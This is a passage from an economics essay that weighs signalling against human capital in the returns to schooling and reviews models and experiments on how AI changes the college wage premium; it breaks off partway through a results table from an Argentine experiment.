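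The example leaves out the value of putting the right people in the right jobs. But that value shrinks as AI narrows the productivity gap between applicants, because an employer then loses less by choosing the wrong one. So society loses very little when a pure signal becomes worthless because the gap has closed. It would lose more if the gap stayed wide and diplomas stopped showing who was able.

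Losing skills is more serious. If a course raises a worker's output from 1 to 2 and people stop taking it, the economy loses 1 for each of them, and not all of that loss falls on the workers. Commenting on Caplan's table, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected that it ignored the benefits of education to other people, such as those from the highly educated engineers who built the internet. A fall in the price of a skill is not in itself such a loss. If a machine drafts contracts as well as a lawyer does, lawyers may earn less, but clients still get their contracts and pay less for them. But everyone loses if people stop learning to do things that machines cannot yet do well.

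A government that cut support for education because it saw degrees only as signals would save some waste but also lose some skill. The usual case for subsidising education is that its benefits spread beyond the student. Caplan replies, according to a Cato Institute review of his book, that signalling leads people to study even when the cost to society exceeds the benefit. Spence's model supports him, because a subsidy that makes study cheaper for everyone raises the amount of schooling needed to distinguish more able workers from less able ones, without raising output. But this holds only if education is purely a signal, and *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable* (Huntington-Klein, 2018) concludes that the evidence generally rejects both pure signalling and pure human capital.

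Employers can see how many years someone studied, but they have only a rough idea of what they learned. Pay therefore rewards time in college at once and learning only later, as employers find out what a worker can do. Graetz concludes that people probably spend too long in school but learn too little there, and that the missing skills reduce output by up to 22 percent. If he is right, society would lose little by shortening courses, as long as students learned at least as much in them.

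## How much of the return is skill and how much is signal

If machines supply what colleges teach, the part of graduates' extra pay that rewards a signal of ability will last longer than the part that rewards taught skill. The two parts are hard to separate because an extra year of school raises pay whether it teaches skills or signals ability. Kaymak (2025), in *Quantifying the Signaling Role of Education*, shows that in a separating equilibrium, where workers of different ability choose different amounts of schooling, wages for any given set of schooling choices look the same whether signalling matters a great deal or not at all.

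Studies of changes in the school-leaving age rule out selection but not signalling, because employers who don't know about the change may overrate the people it kept in school. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does the returns to education literature really test the signaling model?* (2011) that workers who got extra schooling by luck or law should then see their wage advantage shrink once employers see their work. He argued that they do better in the long run than a signalling model implies. So the interpretation of this evidence depends on how fast employers learn about workers and what they know to begin with.

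### The case that data cannot settle it

Huntington-Klein argues that no amount of wage data can show how much of the return to education is skill and how much is signal. Education changes what graduates know, whom they meet, what they believe about themselves and what employers believe about them. To measure the signal's share, a researcher would have to classify each of these changes as skill or signal and then measure how much it raises pay, but few of them are only one or the other. Huntington-Klein imagines a student who learns Shakespeare at college, quotes him in a job interview and gets the job. College taught a skill that raised the student's pay, but the skill may not make the student any better at the job.

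A second difficulty is that "ability" in both theories covers anything that makes someone a better worker, including traits that no test measures. A believer in human capital can therefore explain poor test results by saying that students learned to hand work in on time, while a believer in signalling can accept that students' skills explain their pay but say that employers took those skills as a sign of something else. Evidence on whole countries doesn't help much either, because studies disagree about how much education speeds up growth, and signalling could also raise output by getting people into suitable jobs.

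Huntington-Klein claims that if the return to education is part skill and part signal, no researcher can tell how much is each. In a review, Jake Vigdor found the argument "persuasive if somewhat depressing" and noted that earlier estimates of signalling's share ran from 10 to 80 percent.

The argument is strongest against studies that try to separate skill from signal. A researcher can instead compare how much schooling raises pay with how much it raises output, whatever the channel. Huntington-Klein recommends a similar comparison, between the benefits to the student and the benefits to everyone else. This approach requires a situation in which employers misjudge some workers and judge similar workers correctly.

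### Reforms that employers could and could not see

Between 1960 and 1975 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but its 732 municipalities made the change in different years, so two boys of the same age in neighbouring places could face different rules. Aryal and colleagues used these differences to estimate the private and social returns to schooling separately.

Suppose a boy stays at school until the ninth year only because the law requires it. An employer who does not know this will take the extra schooling as a sign of ability and pay for the supposed ability as well as for anything the boy learned. An employer who knows about the law will pay only for what the boy learned. The boy's extra pay is therefore the private return in the first case and the social return in the second.

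There was no record of what Norwegian employers knew about the reform's timing, so Aryal and colleagues inferred it from geography. They assumed that employers knew the date the reform reached the largest municipality in their local labour market, since newspapers would have covered it, but not the dates for the smaller places nearby, which had about 3,500 people on average and whose dates no public database listed. Their data cover earnings up to 2014 for 718,237 men born between 1950 and 1980. The reform lengthened schooling by only about a quarter of a year on average, because most boys would have stayed in school anyway.

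Among men from the smaller places, a year of school raised earnings by 19.8 percent at the start of a career. The gain shrank quickly over the first five years and settled at around 5.5 percent after about fifteen years. Among men from the main towns, it averaged 8.8 percent and did not clearly fall with experience. This pattern would fit employers at first overrating the men from the smaller places and then correcting their mistake.

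The model behind the estimates describes how fast they learned. After t years of work, employers still give the diploma this weight in judging a worker's ability:

Weight = (1 − k) / (1 + (t − 1)k)

Here k is the speed of learning, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once), which Aryal and colleagues estimate at 0.505. The weight falls from 1 on the first day to 0.495 after one year, 0.16 after five and 0.06 after fifteen. If the value of skill stays constant over a career, the return at any point is 5.5 percent plus the weight times 14.3 percentage points, the difference between the first and last returns. That gives 12.6 percent after one year and 7.8 percent after five.

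Over a whole career, the private return is 7.9 percent a year and the social return is 5.4 percent. The 2.5-point gap is the signal, which makes up about 30 percent of the private return. Although the signal fades within a few years, its share is this large because a rate of return gives more weight to money that arrives early.

The 30 percent estimate is based on how much the return to a year of school fell with experience among the men from the smaller places. Subtracting one group's return from the other's would give a negative value for the signal, because the men from the main towns gained more from a year of school than the men from the smaller places did in the long run. The main-town group serves mainly to check that the value of skill does not itself fall with experience.

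The estimate understates the signal's share of the return if some employers did know the reform dates for the smaller places. It could also be too low because people learn in their early jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Some dangers in estimating signaling and human capital premia* (2013) raises the question of whether someone who signals their way into a first job, learns a lot there and earns more for life has received a return to signalling or to learning. If many Norwegians did this, part of the lasting 5.5 percent belongs to the signal.

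The same reform offers separate evidence that school taught something. Norway tested its conscripts at about eighteen, and Aryal and colleagues find that an extra year of school raised their intelligence scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is close to the 3.7 IQ points that Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway found in a 2012 study of the same reform. From the link between scores and earnings, Aryal and colleagues calculate that the gain is worth 3.2 percent in pay, nearly 60 percent of the social return. The calculation is rough because it assumes that higher scores cause the higher pay, but it suggests that much of what these boys gained was general reasoning rather than the facts on the syllabus. A machine that supplies the facts would not replace that gain, though one that reasons well might lower what employers pay for it.

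### Occupations where employers learn at different speeds

Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compared occupations instead of school reforms. Where employers soon discover what a worker can do, a diploma matters less as a signal, so people have less reason to study longer. But people may also study longer for some jobs because those jobs make more use of what school teaches. To separate these two explanations, Kaymak looked at which jobs able people choose. Signalling burdens them most, because they have to study much longer than is useful to stand out. They should therefore avoid occupations where the signal matters most and prefer those where skill pays best.

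The data follow 2,588 American men from 1979 to 2004. All had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of cognitive ability whose results their employers presumably never saw. Kaymak divided occupations into a group with higher average scores, such as professionals, managers and clerks, and a group with lower scores, such as craftsmen, drivers and labourers. In both groups, pay reflected the men's scores more closely as they gained experience, mostly within the first ten to fifteen years. Employers in the higher-scoring group found out more about workers' ability when hiring but learned more slowly afterwards.

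Kaymak estimates that a year of school adds 6.4 percent to productivity and that its value as a signal adds another 2.4 percent to pay, which makes the signal 27 percent of the total. As a check, Kaymak looked at men with more than 22 years of experience, whose employers should have learned nearly everything about their productivity by then. Their pay was 6.8 percent higher for each year of schooling, close to the model's 6.4 percent estimate for skill.

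The occupations whose workers had more schooling for a given test score also attracted more able men, which is hard to explain if signalling dominates. But the data are thin for separating skill from signal. The estimated learning speeds, 0.19 and 0.33, have margins of error too wide to show that they differ, and signalling is almost equally strong in the two groups. The split therefore depends heavily on how the model assumes schooling and ability combine. The method gives almost the same share as the Norwegian reform, which is reassuring because the two approaches are so different, but both assume that the signal loses value as employers learn about workers' ability.

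Kaymak also calculates that if the role of signalling halved, the average man would study for 10.5 years instead of 13.1. By the same calculations, if employers could see ability perfectly, lifetime output would rise by the equivalent of 7.6 percent of earnings, because people would spend less time in school and choose more suitable jobs.

### Why Caplan's share is so much larger

Caplan puts signalling's share of the education premium at 80 percent once selection is excluded. His 2012 table shows 40 percent only because, as he explained on Econlib, it divides the whole premium, including selection. The 80 percent figure is the one comparable with the Norwegian 30 percent, and the two still differ.

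The main reason is that Caplan relies on different evidence. Pay rises much more in the year people graduate than in other years of study. *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital?* (Kejriwal, Li and Totty, 2025) reports that the studies Caplan reviews find that a high-school diploma raises pay by 3 to 27 percent and a college degree by 24 to 58 percent, among people with the same number of years in school. If students learn steadily, the last year should add no more to pay than the one before, so Caplan interprets the jump as a reward for proving that one can finish. He also cites evidence that college students retain little of what they learn.

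Huntington-Klein replies that skill alone can produce such a jump, and simulates a million students who start with equal ability. Each year every student learns a random amount and the college fails the bottom tenth. Employers pay people the average ability of those who left after the same number of years. Pay rises by 28 percent for the second year, 31 percent for the third and 115 percent for the fourth, when the remaining students graduate. Everyone who left earlier had failed, so the graduates look far better by comparison. In this example the diploma is a signal of what people learned in college. If AI supplied those skills, the jump would disappear.

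The difference between the estimates also depends on career stage. In the Norwegian figures, 14.3 points of the initial 19.8 percent return disappear as employers learn what workers can do, so the signal accounts for 72 percent of the return when people start work, which is close to Caplan's figure. Caplan's answer to the later decline, as Huntington-Klein reports it, is that a credential helps people get a better job, which then makes them more productive.

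Kejriwal and colleagues come closest to Caplan's numbers. They followed Americans who worked before finishing their education, so they could compare the same person's pay before and after a degree. They treated ability as a set of unmeasured skills whose market value may change from year to year, and estimated those skills from each person's history of pay and schooling instead of from test scores. This answers Huntington-Klein's complaint that tests miss much of what employers value.

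The study attributes 47 percent of the apparent return to selection, 39 percent to diplomas and 14 percent to skill. Once selection is removed, signalling accounts for 74 percent of the return. Nearly all of the signalling effect comes from the college degree rather than the high-school diploma. But 74 percent is better read as an upper estimate, because the study counts the whole effect of a degree as signal, which Huntington-Klein disputes. People who take jobs before finishing their studies may also differ from those who go straight through. Still, the study covers college, which the Norwegian reform does not, and signalling may matter more there.

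### Changing the diploma or the teaching

A diploma's value is easier to isolate where students must pass an exit exam to graduate from high school, as some American states require. Students who score just above and just below the pass mark know nearly the same things, but those above it are much more likely to get the diploma, so any later difference in pay should reflect the diploma itself. Clark and Martorell made this comparison with records from Texas and Florida in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014). They first put the premium at under 5 percent, about a quarter of earlier estimates, but Huntington-Klein reports that their final study found no signalling effect in any group.

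This fits the small role that Kejriwal and colleagues estimate for the high-school diploma. It provides little evidence about college degrees, or about stronger students, who would score well above the pass mark.

Passing an exam can also affect where and what students study. *Returns to Education Quality for Low-Skilled Students* (Canaan and Mouganie, 2016) compares French students who barely passed the school-leaving exam at the first attempt with those who barely failed. Both groups got the same amount of higher education, but those who passed got into institutions with better students and were more likely to study science and technology. At ages 27 to 29 they earned 12.5 percent more. They may have learned more, or employers may have valued the names of their institutions.

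In a 2018 study, Carolina Arteaga examined a leading Colombian university that cut the coursework required for its economics and business degrees, while its students and the name on the diploma stayed the same for a time. If employers paid only for the diploma, graduates' pay should not have changed. Arteaga found a large drop in early pay, which is strong evidence that employers also paid for what the courses taught.

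Huntington-Klein, who describes the study, objects that leading employers in the region tested applicants on the material the university had dropped. Graduates might have lost good jobs by failing those tests, even if the material was useless at work. The exact share of the return that comes from skill is therefore uncertain, but the result is still evidence against the idea that employers consider only the diploma.

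### What the shares mean for someone choosing a degree

The earlier investment example shows how much the disagreement matters to a student. In that example, a four-year degree cost 3.8 years of high-school pay in lost wages, and there was a 10 percent chance each year that AI would wipe out the premium. Under the table's assumptions, AI threatens only the skill part of the premium, and the signal part lasts for the whole career.

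| Estimate | Evidence | Signal's share of what schooling adds to pay | Value of the premium, in years of high-school pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaymak | American men in different occupations | 27% | 5.3 |
| Aryal and colleagues | Norwegian men kept in school by law | 30% | 5.6 |
| Kejriwal and colleagues | Americans before and after degrees | 74% | 9.9 |
| Caplan | Pay jumps at graduation and what students retain | 80% | 10.5 |

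The degree breaks even if signalling accounts for about 11 percent of the return, or 22 percent with tuition of $15,000 a year. Every estimate in the table is higher than that. So a student who expects the signal to keep its value does not need to know which estimate is right, although a government deciding how much to subsidise college does. But the signal will keep its value only if AI leaves a gap between what more able and less able people produce.

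These shares also come from people unlike a future surgeon or research scientist. The Norwegian estimate covers boys whom the law kept in school for up to two more years, and the exit-exam results cover students who nearly failed. Kaymak's data end in 2004 and the Norwegian earnings data in 2014, long before AI could do graduate-level work. None of these studies follows people through twenty years of education and compares the result with stopping earlier.

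The few findings on postgraduate degrees point towards signalling. Huntington-Klein cites a 2012 study by Andrew Hussey, which found that the higher pay of people with business master's degrees did not reflect higher productivity. Matthew Chingos and Paul Peterson found in 2011 that teachers with a master's degree in education were no more effective than others, although many pay scales reward the degree. The teacher result is weak evidence of signalling, because a contract sets the extra pay and the employer does not need to infer anything from the degree. Neither result applies easily to medicine, where hospitals watch trainees at work for years and the law requires the qualification.

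### When a degree becomes common

A credential can lose value without any change in technology. India had roughly 7,500 colleges in 1990 and more than 40,000 by 2015, and most of the new ones were private and of very uneven quality. *Degrees of Devaluation* (Mishra, 2026) combines wage surveys from 1987 to 2011 with counts of new colleges in 91 districts across six states. It looks at people who graduated after 2004 in districts where many colleges opened, and compares them with graduates elsewhere, earlier graduates and people who had no degree.

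In a district with average expansion, the recent graduates earned about 9 percent less than comparable graduates in low-expansion districts. The gap was about 35 percent for graduates from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution recognises as disadvantaged. Graduates still earned nearly three times as much as non-graduates in Mishra's main estimate.

Mishra explains the unequal losses by what employers know about graduates besides their degrees. An employer who can't tell a good college from a bad one looks for other clues, such as family connections or a parent's occupation. Graduates from disadvantaged groups have fewer of these to offer, so employers rely more on their beliefs about the group, and these graduates lose the most when the average degree loses credibility. In the wage data, disadvantaged people who graduated before 2004 had no extra penalty.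 The wages of non-graduates did not fall in the same districts, so a general slump is an unlikely cause. However, disadvantaged workers without degrees did slightly better in districts with more college expansion, so something besides the colleges was probably affecting local wages.

The wage data cannot show whether employers trusted the new degrees less or whether the new graduates had learned less. Mishra found only a weak and irregular link between the number of new colleges in a district and the share of people there with degrees. This makes poor teaching a more likely cause than the number of graduates. A degree that certifies less learning loses value whether employers pay for skill or for signal.

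## What machine-supplied knowledge does to the price of schooling

A degree can lose value because colleges teach badly, as seems to have happened in India, or, even if they teach as well as ever, because a machine gives the same knowledge to people who never enrolled. Economists have modelled three possible effects of AI. It might replace what people learn at school, change who is able to do a job, or bring so much new technology that employers pay more for people who learn quickly. The models leave out signalling and assume that employers pay people for what they produce, so they apply only to the skill part of the return to schooling, which makes up 20 to 73 percent of the total in the estimates compared earlier.

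### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the rules of contract law or the correct dose of a drug. Tacit knowledge is judgment gained by practice that is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that much of what skilled people know is tacit. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who has learned to feel when the tension in a tissue is wrong. They also cite a 2006 study by Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano, which found that heart surgeons' performance was partly specific to the hospital where they operated.

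Their model assumes that people gain codified knowledge at school and tacit knowledge at work. This is a simplification, since a surgeon's training includes years of both. A worker has an amount E of codified knowledge, which grows with schooling, and AI supplies a further amount M. A fact is equally useful from either source, so the two add up to one input, Z:

Z = E + M

Output depends on Z and on the worker's tacit knowledge, and pay rises in proportion to output. If one more year of school raises E by a proportion λ, the return to schooling is:

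r = λ × θ × h

Here h is the human share of codified knowledge, E divided by Z, and the output share θ is the percentage by which output rises when Z rises by one percent. The formula follows because a year of school raises E by a proportion λ. Since E is only a share h of Z, this raises Z by a proportion λh, and output and pay by θλh.

Without AI, h is 1. Suppose λ is 0.2 and θ is 0.5, which gives the usual return of 10 percent a year. A high-school graduate has 100 units of codified knowledge and earns $1,000 a week, and four years of college raise the units to 223. The table shows what happens as AI supplies more codified knowledge, if the high-school and college graduates have the same tacit knowledge and θ stays at 0.5.

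| Units supplied by AI | High-school graduate's weekly pay | College graduate's weekly pay | College wage premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,492 | 40 log points (49%) |
| 100 | $1,414 | $1,796 | 24 log points (27%) |
| 1,000 | $3,317 | $3,497 | 5 log points (5%) |

AI raises both people's pay, but it does more for the high-school graduate, who knew less. The first 100 units double the codified knowledge that the high-school graduate can use and add less than half to the college graduate's. Pay could still fall if competition lowered the price of the work. If the price fell by 40 percent in the second row, the high-school graduate would earn $849 and the college graduate $1,078, both less than before AI, and the premium would still be 24 log points.

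In the earlier investment example, a lasting premium of 18 percent covered the pay forgone during a four-year degree, not counting tuition. The premium here drops below 18 percent once AI supplies a little over 200 units of knowledge, about twice what a high-school graduate knows.

The output share θ may also change. In the example, 100 units from AI lower the high-school graduate's return to one more year from 10 percent to 5. The return falls to about 3 percent if codified and tacit knowledge are complements, so that more facts are of little use without more judgment, and only to about 6 percent if one can easily stand in for the other. These figures assume elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 2, and equal amounts of the two kinds of knowledge at the start. Levy Yeyati and colleagues prove that the return falls whatever the elasticity.

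If the two kinds of knowledge are complements, AI also raises the return to experience, especially in the first years of work, when people learn fastest from practice. This gain may disappear later in a career, because some experience consists of routines for older tools. Levy Yeyati and colleagues find this pattern, and a lower return to schooling, in the wages of Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. On this account, long study has become more costly because it postpones years of practice that now pay better.

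The result depends on AI supplying codified knowledge rather than judgment. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that in two other recent models, one by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs and one by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, AI supplies the tacit or context-specific part. If AI doubled only the stock of tacit knowledge in the example with complements, the return to schooling would rise from 10 percent to about 13 percent. If it doubled both kinds, the return would fall to 5 percent. Doubling both looks closer to the evidence, because in the tests of AI research described earlier, models designed experiments more efficiently than experts, a skill researchers usually learn by practice.

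The model also assumes that a worker's own knowledge and the machine's are interchangeable. If people need their own knowledge to catch a machine's mistakes, as Krishnamurthi argues, the two are complements and the return to schooling could rise.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Long training also qualifies people for jobs that others cannot do. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, ask what happens to pay in such jobs when machines take over some of the tasks. Their two main assumptions are that someone who can do a difficult task can also do any easier one, but not the reverse, and that every worker in the job must do all the tasks that machines do not. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can do the job.

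Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mainly lost basic bookkeeping and kept the work that needed specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do what remained, and real pay rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17, while the number of jobs fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as checking prices against government support levels, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. More people could now do the job, and the number of clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million while their pay fell from $14.30 an hour to $12.43.

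Much else changed in those years, so two occupations prove little on their own. Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and matched them to wages and employment in 303 occupations. They scored the expertise in each task by its vocabulary, assuming that specialists use words that are rare elsewhere. Relative to other occupations, pay rose in those that lost easy tasks and fell in those that lost expert ones. Employment moved the other way. The pattern also held when they predicted the change in expertise only from the routine tasks each job had contained in 1977, which makes it less likely that rising pay caused the change in tasks.

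The results bear on the pessimists' third premise, that employers will pay less once machines can do graduates' tasks. Employers may pay more if the machines do the easy part of the job. But a good salary today is little protection against a later fall in pay. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay in an expert job keeps rising as machines take over harder tasks, then drops at once to the level of unskilled work when they can do the hardest. Pay in real occupations would fall less abruptly, since employers adopt machines at different times. Still, a student who judged a profession by its recent pay could see steady gains until shortly before the fall.

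The model depends on customers buying much more of a service when it gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks might have lost jobs because customers already had all the accounting they wanted, which would weaken their own explanation.

A study of job advertisements suggests that AI has begun to have similar effects. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of advertisements from 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Human resources specialists are among those who gain, because AI does their paperwork and leaves them the difficult cases. Junior software engineers are among those who lose, because AI can do the expert part of their work. The gain seems small, since *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of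 AI* calls wages in the first group "slightly higher". The loss is less certain. King's College London reports that wages fell where AI could do the expert tasks, but Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026), citing the same study, reports only that advertised wages did not rise.

The effect on the price of schooling depends largely on whether AI more often does the complex work in a job, which removes the expertise people trained for, or the basic work, which concentrates it. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) classifies 52 percent of advertised jobs as the first kind and 22 percent as the second. PwC advises companies on AI, and these figures depend on how it classified the jobs. But if they are roughly right, automation is more likely to remove expertise than to concentrate it.

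### When AI helps more people qualify

AI can also open an expert job to people with less training, without doing the expert task itself. Hosseini and Lichtinger, two Harvard economists, give the example of a nurse practitioner who uses AI guidance to make parts of a diagnosis that once required a doctor. Similarly, paralegals might prepare documents that once required a lawyer.

When AI supplies knowledge that doctors and lawyers spent years learning, it has two opposite effects on their pay. Each of them gets more done, which raises pay if demand grows enough, but more people can compete with them, which lowers pay. To compare the two effects, Hosseini and Lichtinger asked language models to rate the training needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without an AI assistant. They also estimated how much time AI would save on each task and put the results into a model of the whole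 labour market.

In the model, competition hurts pay most in occupations in the upper middle of the wage scale. Many people are nearly qualified for these jobs, so a small cut in the training needed lets many of them in. Very few people are nearly qualified for the most expert occupations, so even a large cut lets in few. Workers in those occupations also save the most time, and their pay rises sharply. Pay at the bottom rises modestly, because some workers move up and fewer people compete for the jobs they left. On balance, inequality between occupations increases.

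AI could reduce the return to a first degree or a short professional course, such as a paralegal certificate, and raise the return to the longest training, such as a surgeon's. But this result depends on language models' estimates of how much easier AI makes each task, which Hosseini and Lichtinger admit are hard to check, and on the assumption that the tasks in each job stay the same. And even with an excellent AI assistant, a nurse practitioner can't compete for work that the law reserves for doctors.

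### Schooling as the ability to adapt

These models mostly take the technology that people work with as given. If new technologies keep arriving, how fast people learn them also matters. Nelson and Phelps (1966) gave this idea its standard form in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They argued that education matters especially in work that requires people to adapt to change, whereas economists had usually assumed that it equips people for particular jobs.

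In one of their models, people's methods lag behind the best available. Each year people improve their methods by a fraction of the gap, and the fraction is larger for more educated people. Suppose the best methods improve by 3 percent a year, and the fraction is 0.1 for a less educated worker and 0.2 for a more educated one. Each worker's gap settles where their own methods also improve by 3 percent a year. The best methods are then 30 percent better than the less educated worker's and 15 percent better than the more educated worker's. If output depends only on methods, the more educated worker produces 13 percent more (1.30 divided by 1.15).

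If the best methods improve by 6 percent a year, both gaps double and the advantage grows to 23 percent. Faster progress therefore raises the value of education, even if everything on the syllabus is out of date, because the calculation does not include what graduates know about any particular tool.

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, use a similar idea to explain the rise in the American college premium. They assume that college-educated workers have an advantage in learning new technologies, and that this advantage fades as the technologies become standardised and easier to use. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), they measured this by tracing 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. The share of jobs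 associated with a technology that require a degree falls from 57 percent when it first appears to 34 percent eighty years later.

The college premium therefore depends on how many of the technologies in use are new. Before 1970, inventors created 25 to 30 new technologies a year by this measure. The number peaked at nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. When Hassan and colleagues put this burst into their model, the premium in the model rose by 32 percent between 1980 and 2010, then began to fall.

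A simplified example shows why the premium rises while invention is speeding up but later falls back, even if invention stays fast. Suppose half the technologies in use are new and half are old. With the measured shares, about 46 percent of the jobs need a degree. If the number of new technologies doubles, two thirds are new, and 49 percent of the jobs need a degree. Once that larger group has aged, and new technologies are still arriving at the doubled rate, half are new again and the figure returns to 46 percent.

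*New Technologies and the College Premium* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2025), an earlier draft, attributed only about a quarter of the growth in demand for college workers since 1980 to the pace of invention, and the rest to other changes in how firms produce things. It also predicted that if the pace of invention did not change again, the college premium would decline slowly and be only halfway back to its long-run level by 2080. That is much gentler than the sudden loss in the pessimists' argument, but the calculation did not allow for AI.

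Job records also suggest that expertise is worth most while it is new. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) identifies new kinds of work by finding job titles that the US Census Bureau had not listed before. "Artificial intelligence specialist", for example, first appeared in 2000. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3 percent of American workers had a job title introduced since 1970. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold such a title than high-school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county.

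New work paid 1.8 log points more than existing work for otherwise similar people, and 3.8 log points more if it came from a new technology. The premium was 4.7 log points for job titles introduced after 2000, 1.6 for those from the 1980s and 1990s, and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. The premium seems to fade as expertise spreads, but all the wages come from the same recent years, so the newest titles may have paid more from the start.

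These gains are small beside a college premium of 57 log points. If the only way advanced degrees raised pay was by making people 2.9 percentage points more likely to get work that paid 1.8 log points more, they would add about 0.05 log points on average. This estimate understates the benefit, because comparing people within the same occupation leaves out what they gain by moving into a better one. Before any adjustments, people in new work earned 15.6 log points more. Even so, the evidence for the adaptation argument shows more clearly who takes up new work than how much of graduates' pay that work explains.

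The Census list stops at 2018, before today's language models. Indeed Hiring Lab counted 264 distinct job titles mentioning AI in American job advertisements in 2022, 159 in 2023 and 822 in the first quarter of 2026. AI is therefore adding new kinds of work as well as removing old tasks, although the count does not show how many of these jobs need a degree.

Quick learners may also have been quick before they went to college. Hassan and colleagues note in the earlier draft that their model would work even if the ability to adapt were innate, because fast learners would tend to get more education. The premium would still rise with the pace of invention, but part of it would reflect ability that people had before college. The best evidence that school itself helps is the rise in intelligence scores after the Norwegian reform. That gain came from an eighth or ninth year of school, and a fifteenth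 or twentieth year may not have the same effect.

### Whether AI will do the adapting

The adaptation argument depends on new technology being hard to learn, and AI may make it easier. A worker who can ask a machine how to use an unfamiliar program has less need of a colleague with a degree. In the Nelson and Phelps example, the educated worker's 13 percent advantage disappears if AI lets the less educated worker catch up just as fast. If AI doubles both workers' catch-up speed and the pace of progress, the advantage stays at 13 percent. In this model, AI raises the value of education only if it speeds up progress more than it speeds up learning.

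The model by Hassan and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the technologies in use are spread evenly in age from new to eighty years old, and the share of a technology's jobs that need a degree falls steadily from 57 to 34 percent over those eighty years. On average, 46 percent of the jobs need a degree. If AI shortened the fall to twenty years, the average would drop to 37 percent. Inventing more technologies each year would raise the average only temporarily, because any steady pace of invention leads to the same mix of ages. A lasting recovery would require old technologies to go out of use sooner as well. If none lasted more than twenty years, the average would return to 46 percent.

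Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate how pay might change if AI made learning easier. In an extension of their model, workers who change occupation must retrain, and AI shortens the retraining by different amounts for different moves. Inequality between occupations then falls by about 9 percent in the long run, and roughly 80 percent of that fall happens in the first nine years. Most of the overall fall is in the upper half of the wage scale, because more people can retrain for well-paid work. Nine years is about as long as college followed by a doctorate, so someone who started that path when retraining became easier would graduate after most of the fall. The extension covers only retraining, not the productivity gains that increased inequality in their main model.

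In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) used the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay. They then simulated an economy in which AI speeds up some tasks, takes over others and makes others simpler. With moderate AI progress, average pay rises by 28 percent, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent, mainly because less skilled people can do work that was once beyond them. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs. As a result, law, political science and philosophy degrees become less valuable, and engineering and architecture degrees become more valuable.

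This seems to contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger's main result, that inequality rises. In both models, AI opens skilled jobs to less skilled people, but the models differ on how AI changes the productivity of people already in those jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that the most expert occupations save the most time, which widens the pay gap. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, faster work and automation raise average pay but barely change inequality. Both results depend on language models' ratings of tasks, and neither is an observation of AI's effect on wages.

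Althoff and Reichardt also allow for the possibility that skilled people learn to use AI sooner, as surveys suggest they do. The wage ratio then falls by 15 percent instead of 24, so the educated's faster adaptation offsets a little over a third of the equalising effect. This advantage would shrink if AI tools became easier to use or employers gave everyone the same training. Average pay would then rise by much more than the 0.3 percent it gains when less skilled people are slow to adopt AI.

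AI agents might also learn the new technology on a worker's behalf. If an agent reads the manual, writes the code and runs the program, the worker only has to decide what to do with it. Learning the program quickly would then be worth little, whether the worker gained that ability in college or was born with it. Choosing which new methods to adopt would still be valuable, and the studies of AI-written research proposals described earlier suggest that AI is weaker at choosing questions than at designing ways to answer them. Long education may help people make such choices, but none of the economic models discussed here measures whether it does.

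## Experiments on the education gap with and without AI

The economic models rely on assumptions about how much AI helps people with different amounts of schooling, but experiments can measure this. Researchers give an AI assistant to randomly chosen participants and compare their work with that of the others. Some researchers then take the assistant away to see what people can do alone.

### A business problem with and without AI

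In late 2025 the economist Guillermo Cruces and four colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 for the experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The 520 people in the less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of a college program, if any. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of one. About half of each group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

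Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, which took most people about ten minutes, and good answers earned up to $18 in gift cards. Cruces and colleagues gave two thirds of the marks for content and one third for writing. A language model marked the answers, and two students who marked a tenth of them gave very similar scores.

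Afterwards, without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the same problem to the boss and answer two multiple-choice questions about it. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Zero is the average for less educated people who never had the assistant.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
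| Main task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up without AI, after doing the task without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
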